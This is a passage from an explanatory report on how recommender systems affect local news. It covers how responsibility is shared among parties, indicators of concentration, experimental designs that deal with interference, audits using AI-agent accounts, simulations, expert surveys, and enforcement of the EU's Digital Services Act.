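Under the same rule, the million readers are also responsible, which may let platforms off too lightly. A company could describe the closures as something that society did to itself. Floridi partly answers this, because each party bears full responsibility rather than a share, so adding readers doesn't reduce the platform's responsibility. But the rule can only be a starting point, because it treats a person who tapped on one national story like the company that designed the ranking. Floridi allows exceptions, and differences in control, foresight and profit are plausible grounds for them.

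| Party | Control | Foresight | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Sets the ranking for everyone | Can see publishers' traffic fall | Earns more if engagement rises |
| Engineer at the platform | Some, within targets that managers set | May see only one part of the system | Indirect |
| National publisher | Little | Little | Gains readers |
| Individual reader | Almost none | Almost none | A slightly better feed |

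The platform differs from its readers most clearly in how much control it has. It can restore a million views a day to local news with one change to its ranking, while a single reader who goes back to local news changes almost nothing.

Graff's standard for negligence is that a company knew of a risk or should have known, so a platform could be negligent even if it did not predict the closures. He also cites van de Poel and Royakkers, who observe that an organisation may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could. For example, one team may know about the new ranking, another that publishers' traffic has fallen, and a third that publishers are complaining. The first closure might surprise even a careful company, but the tenth should not. A company also cannot excuse itself by choosing not to look at figures already on its own servers.

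Profit is a weaker ground for blame. A charity that used the same ranking would have done the same damage, and the national publisher gained readers without doing anything wrong. Profit matters more in deciding who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with causality, blame, liability and the duties of a role, and these need not all fall on the same party. The platform may be the only party able to repair the ranking, its managers may deserve blame if they ignored warnings, and everyone who gained could reasonably help pay to restore local reporting.

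### Who may decide what a healthy information ecosystem is

The claim that the platform should have protected local news assumes that someone has the right to decide how much local news a region should see. The platform has the technical means, but it profits from the result and nobody elected it. An elected government has a mandate, but local papers investigate its members. Users can adjust their own feeds or have an assistant do it, but no individual's settings will keep a newspaper open.

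Every ranking rule favours somebody. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours accounts that post often. Whoever writes the rule influences what information the public sees, so the practical dispute is about who should do it and who can hold them to account.

Milano, Mittelstadt and their co-authors warn against leaving a platform and a regulator to decide what is harmful. Ideas about harm change as public understanding grows, and a list that officials enforce today could obstruct that change and restrict speech. They prefer a "civic model", in which people can see some of what others receive and how the monitoring body works. An independent regulator would still set and enforce rules. The Knight essay similarly rejects a return to a time when a few unaccountable editors chose what to publish.

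Some decisions are less dangerous to hand to a public body than others. If it ruled on which account of a council scandal was true, it would have power over the council's critics. If it instead required feeds to reserve places for local reporting from any publisher that names its writers and corrects its errors, it wouldn't have to rule on a particular story. That requirement still isn't neutral, because someone must define "local", and each reserved place displaces a post that the user might have preferred.

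A region's residents could also vote against such a rule. If they understood what they stood to lose and still chose the livelier feed, few structural grounds for criticism would remain, apart from the interests of people who could not vote, such as children. But anyone the platform had deceived would still have been individually wronged, regardless of the vote.

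## How systemic effects can be assessed

Assessing a systemic effect requires indicators that describe a whole population and, usually harder to obtain, an estimate of what would have happened without the change. For example, residents voting on whether feeds should reserve places for local news need to know how the current ranking affects their newspapers. They can't learn this from the user averages on a platform's usual dashboard.

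### What to measure

Concentration of exposure is the easiest indicator to calculate, because platforms already log who sees what. Besides the Gini coefficient, economists use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each source's share of views:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally popular sources that would produce the same index. The table applies both measures to four newspapers.

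| Shares of all views | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal papers | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 50%, 50% (two papers have closed) | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the Gini coefficient is back to 0 because the two surviving papers are equal. Anyone who used only this coefficient and dropped closed papers from the data would miss the closures.

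Neither measure shows whether the sources are independent. If three of four papers reprint the same agency's stories, readers have two sources of reporting. An assessment should also count the organisations that do their own reporting and record how many survive each year. Falls in their income and traffic give earlier warning than closures do.

Measuring variety requires separate figures for how varied the content is for each user and how much it differs between users. Measuring opinion requires repeated interviews with the same people, as well as a measure of the spread of opinions.

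To measure the accuracy of widely held beliefs, researchers can ask people factual questions with known answers. The average score doesn't show how many mistakes are widely shared, so researchers can also measure the share of questions that most people get wrong. For example, people in two towns might each answer ten questions and get eight right on average. If mistakes in the first town are spread evenly across the questions, 80% of people get each question right, and the share of questions that most people get wrong is 0%. If everyone in the second town gets the same two questions wrong, that share is 20%.

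### What researchers have measured so far

Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, classified 144 articles about social media, online shopping, city navigation and generative AI. They separated studies of real data from simulations, then divided each group into controlled studies, which compare people who get different recommendations, and observational studies, which don't.

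Observational studies were the most common in all four areas. Only a few of the 53 articles on social media were controlled studies of real users, because such studies usually need a platform's cooperation. All the studies of generative AI were simulations. Online shopping had the largest share of controlled studies, partly because shops profit from knowing the effects of their recommendations and partly because shoppers affect one another less.

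The survey has 13 categories of outcome, six of them at the systemic level: concentration, diversity, echo chambers, inequality, polarization and volume. None covers the accuracy of people's beliefs or the survival of information sources. In one of the 2020 Facebook experiments, users' political knowledge fell when reshared posts were removed from their feeds. The survey mentions this finding but, having no category for it, lists the study under polarization and volume.

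In their survey, Pappalardo and colleagues describe polarization as a consistent finding across studies and platforms, but most of the controlled studies they review found no significant change in it. Their claims about research gaps are better supported. Researchers have paid much less attention to how users' choices change the recommender than to the reverse, and few have followed the whole feedback loop. They recommend measuring outcomes again each time a platform retrains its model.

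### When the comparison group changes too

Suppose sensational posts make up 10% of everyone's feed. A platform gives a randomly chosen half of its users a new ranking that rewards sensational posts. Creators notice and write more of them. Both groups of users see posts by the same creators, so the sensational share rises to 14% in both, and comparing the groups shows no difference. If the platform then releases the ranking to everyone, creators respond twice as strongly and the share reaches 18%.

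This is interference, in which treating one participant also changes outcomes for the others. It violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Recruiting more users would not help, because with ten million people in each half, the estimate would still be zero, only more precise.

Pappalardo and colleagues suggest drawing the two groups from different social communities. Platforms can also randomise whole regions, or switch everyone back and forth between the old and new rankings. The table shows the effect that would be measured under each design in the example, where the true effect of full release is 8 percentage points. These figures assume that creators respond in proportion to how much of their audience has the new ranking, and that feeds show posts by local creators. Three quarters of each creator's audience is in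 the creator's own community, and the rest is spread across the platform. Each week, creators move a tenth of the way towards the level that the current ranking rewards.

| What the platform randomises | Sensational share with the new ranking | With the old ranking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 14% | 14% | 0 points |
| Whole communities | 17% | 11% | 6 points |
| Alternate weeks, for everyone | 14.2% | 13.8% | 0.4 points |
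| Alternate half-years, for everyone | 17.5% | 10.5% | 7 points |

Randomising the ranking by community captures most of its effect, but misses some because creators also have readers outside their community. Switching the ranking every week captures almost none of the effect, because creators have hardly begun to adjust before it changes back. Switching every six months works much better, but four periods take two years, and an election or a war during one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the ranking.

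Using communities makes estimates less precise because people in the same community resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The formula for AI agents with correlated errors also applies here. If the correlation within a community is only 0.01, a community of 25,000 people provides about as much information as 100 unrelated people. Forty such communities contain a million users but provide only about as much information as 4,000 unrelated people. There are usually even fewer regions, and a flood or a local scandal in one of them can distort the comparison.

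A platform could also give the new ranking to none, half or all of the users in different communities. That would show whether the effect grows steadily as more users get the ranking, which it may not. In a simulation of Milan traffic by Cornacchia and co-workers, which the survey covers, carbon emissions fell when about half of drivers followed a navigation service's routes. When nearly all did, emissions were higher than if nobody had.

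### Test accounts run by outsiders

Outsiders can't change a platform's ranking, but they can open accounts and record what appears in them. The results depend a good deal on how these accounts behave. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 test accounts on YouTube and found filter bubbles and, for some accounts, more recommendations from extremist and conspiracy channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared bots that copied real people's viewing patterns with bots that followed fixed rules, and concluded that the recommender did not steer people towards radical videos. Both results could be right, because an account that always follows the recommendations can end up at videos that few people may actually reach.

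Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, replaced the fixed rules with AI agents. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of 5 November 2024. Each account had one of 14 invented characters, based on census data and a survey of political types. The language model GPT-4o read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. It never wrote anything. Each account visited the algorithmic and chronological feeds four times a day, and the researchers compared them using

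amplification = (share of algorithmic feed ÷ share of chronological feed − 1) × 100%.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% (14 to 70) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% (24 to 42) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% (16 to 32) |
| Political, of any kind | 38.0% | +14% (9 to 20) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (−15 to 2) |

A large percentage increase can be a small change in what users see. The algorithm amplified toxic posts the most in percentage terms, but this added only about 1.5 toxic posts per hundred, compared with more than five for political posts. Averages also hide differences between users. The algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning characters but had no detectable effect on how often right-leaning characters saw them.

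Using agents also made it possible to vary the age, gender or location an account displayed while keeping its character and instructions the same, which can't be done with human volunteers. On average, these changes made little difference. But 26 of the 252 estimates for individual characters were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to these signals in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out in the average. They treat the estimates for individual characters as exploratory because each is based on groups of only 20 accounts.

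All the accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do. Like Milli and colleagues' comparison of the two feeds, the audit also does not measure whether the algorithm changes what creators produce. Repeating the audit every few months with the same characters and language model would show any rise in sensational posts in X's chronological feed, though the audit alone could not establish the cause. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run standard groups of agents in this way.

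### Simulations and how to check them

Closed-loop simulations avoid interference because researchers can run the same artificial society twice, with and without a change. But every result depends on how the simulated users behave, and the programming can affect it too. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommendation and related systems and found that researchers had written the software for 12 of them independently. The studies of filter bubbles also each defined the term in their own way. When two such studies disagree, the cause may be a different theory, a different measure or a mistake in the code. T-RECS is a shared toolkit with interchangeable users, items, creators and algorithms, and the team used it to replicate two earlier simulations.

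*OpenIIR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) offers a similar toolkit in which language models play the users. In its feed simulation, a set of numbers represents each user's beliefs on 8 to 16 topics, and every item the user sees shifts those numbers slightly. The supplied example follows 200 users for 12 simulated weeks and reports the variance of opinion and how evenly exposure is spread over topics. The software saves the language model's version, the instructions, the random seeds and every model call, so that others can replay a run exactly. A replay can expose errors or tampering, but it can't show that people would behave the same way. Zerhoudi therefore reports only comparisons between rankings, not how far people's beliefs would really move.

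Researchers often check whether a simulation reproduces known patterns, but this is a weak test because different causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose two simulations both match a platform where 10% of accounts have 80% of the followers, but the inequality comes from popularity ranking in the first and from those accounts posting better material in the second. If the platform switched to a chronological feed, the first simulation would predict a more equal distribution of followers, while the second would predict hardly any change.

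Predictions are more informative when they are made before the results are known. For instance, a team could publish a forecast of which of several new rankings in a field experiment will reduce polarization, and by how much. The timing is especially important with language models, because their training data may include reports of older experiments.

Researchers should also repeat the simulation with other language models and other descriptions of the users. El and Zou's result on election disinformation disappeared when they described their simulated audience differently. If a conclusion reverses when a different model simulates the users, it probably reflects the model. Agreement between models supports a conclusion only modestly, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

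### Asking experts

Some questions are too broad or too far in the future to test by experiment. The Delphi method puts them to a panel of experts over several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers, which makes it harder for famous or forceful members to sway the rest.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks for the following five years. They considered false information among the five most severe if organisations and governments took no further precautions, and judged the information sector to be one of the three most vulnerable sectors. They thought users and the general public were the most exposed, but assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments,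 regulators and standards bodies.

The panel also estimated the chance of catastrophe, which the study defined by examples such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms. Even with practical precautions in place, the panel gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. False information was not one of them, so the experts seem to think that precautions could help a fair amount with that risk.

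Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Two experts who both answered 10% may also have had different disasters in mind. The question covered AI in general and did not ask for a separate estimate for recommender systems. The study is more useful for deciding which risks to monitor than for estimating how large they are.

### The European Union's duties on systemic risk

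The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this assessment a legal duty, set out across four articles. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission is their main regulator and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

| Article | What it requires | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | An assessment of systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them | The platform |
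| 35 | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The platform |
| 37 | A yearly audit of whether the platform complies with the Act | An independent auditor, at the platform's expense |
| 40 | Access to the platform's data | Regulators, and researchers whom a national regulator has vetted |

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to assess systemic risks, including threats to elections, public debate, health and fundamental rights. According to *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026), this duty covers risks that come from how a service is built and used. Platforms must consider their recommender systems as part of the assessment. In 2025, the EU created a portal for researchers' data requests, and national regulators agreed on common tools for vetting applicants, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

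TikTok's assessment for 2025 is an example of what platforms publish. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the assessment handles "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps serving videos on one theme, such as sadness or body image. TikTok acknowledges that repetition can harm people even when each video is within its rules. But it rates "online engagement risks" only as a whole category, at medium-high before its precautions and medium after them. Its main precaution is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't say in the assessment how much repetition the software allows.

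Isola's strongest criticism is of the evidence for the lower rating. TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software that reduces repetition acts on videos that follow the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by how those people's feeds change. Better evidence could come from having test accounts watch ten sad videos and counting how many of the next hundred are similar, with the software on and off.

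On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's assessment and precautions both broke the Act. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that this was EU officials' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding.

Enforcement started slowly. In late November 2025, the DSA Observatory published *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), which discussed why there had still been no sanctions. The European Commission's list of cases, updated on 24 July 2026, shows three fines since then: €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accused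 Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta's first four annual assessments had identified that risk, and it remained largely unchanged throughout.

Private organisations can also go to court. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) discusses an October 2025 ruling from Amsterdam in a case that the group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. The group complained that Facebook and Instagram switched users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

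The European Commission has been investigating X's chatbot Grok and X's recommender systems since January 2026. Users had asked Grok to alter photographs of real people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images resulted and spread on X. She argues that the Act's duty to assess systemic risks should have helped to prevent this. She doubts that regulators will be able to enforce the Act against more disputed kinds of harm if they can't enforce it in such a clear case.

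### Effects that arise between platforms

Rabbit holes, scam advertisements and Grok's images are serious and widespread, but investigators can trace each to one company's product. The Act's "systemic risk" therefore includes harms that are not systemic effects in the sense used here. The Act is less suited to effects that investigators could not detect in any single company's data.

Assessing each platform separately can miss how concentrated news exposure is across platforms. Suppose two platforms of equal size each divide their news views equally between two outlets. Each platform has a Herfindahl concentration index of 0.5, regardless of which outlets the other shows. If the four outlets are all different, the index for the two platforms combined is 0.25, equivalent to four equal sources. If both platforms show the same two outlets, the combined index is 0.5, equivalent to two equal sources.

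The four platforms that each took 250,000 daily views from local newspapers present the same problem. Each could honestly assess its own change and find that it alone would not close any paper. An AI assistant that selects news from all four might not count as an online platform under the Act, in which case nobody would have to assess it.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers two ways to combine evidence from different platforms. Article 35 requires the board of national regulators, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. Article 40 lets vetted researchers apply for data from several platforms. Both would work better if platforms had to report the same indicators in the same form, such as each news source's share of views in each region, because ratings like "medium" for a broad category can't be added together.

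### A plan for one change

Suppose a large discussion platform, organised into communities as Reddit is, wants to let AI agents post, comment and vote as labelled users. In the EU, a platform above the threshold would probably have to assess this change before making it. A workable plan for the assessment might look like this.

To establish a baseline, the platform records every indicator in 60 similar communities for six months before any labelled agents join. Some unlabelled agents will already be there, so the platform also adds a few test agents of its own to estimate how many agents its detection software misses.

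**Indicators.** The figures cover what people see and believe. Views and votes by agents count only as possible causes.

| Indicator | Measure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Herfindahl index of people's views, by source | Weekly |
| Variety | Differences within and between people's reading | Monthly |
| Agents' influence on ranking | How far sample feeds change when the platform leaves out agents' votes | Monthly |
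| Independent sources | Their share of people's views, their income and the number still active | Monthly for views, yearly for the rest |
| Beliefs and opinions | Factual and political questions to the same people each time | Every six months |

**Comparison groups.** The platform randomly assigns 60 communities to three groups of 20. The first group has no agents, while agents can be at most 5% of accounts in the second and at most 25% in the third. Agents may act only in their own community. Each group also needs its own ranking model, because a model trained on the whole platform would learn agents' preferences and apply them in communities those agents have never entered. These separate models will be somewhat less accurate because each learns from less data.

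Twenty communities per group is a small sample. Suppose that, even without the intervention, the change in independent sources' share of views would vary between communities with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gap of 2.6 points between two groups would then arise by chance in 5% of comparisons, and the trial would reliably detect only a true fall of about 4 points or more. Detecting a fall of about 2 points would take 80 communities per group.

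The trial runs for 18 months, long enough for creators to adapt and for the platform to retrain its models several times. Newspapers and reference sites change more slowly, so the platform keeps agents out of ten communities for at least three more years, even if it admits them everywhere else.

Before the trial starts, the platform and an outside body agree on a rule for stopping it. For example, they might stop if independent sources' share of views in either group with agents fell at least 2.6 percentage points below their share in the agent-free communities. Applied monthly, that rule would raise false alarms too often. Over 18 checks of one group, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60% if the checks were independent. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about 4% but delay stopping by a month. In practice, one month's error tends to persist into the next, so the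 chance with two alarms would be higher than 4%, and the baseline data can show by how much.

The outside body should apply the rule, because the platform may be earning money from the agents by then. Stopping would also require the platform to close the agents' accounts, subtract their votes from its popularity counts, and retrain its ranking models without their data. Otherwise, posts the agents had promoted could stay at the top long after the accounts were closed.
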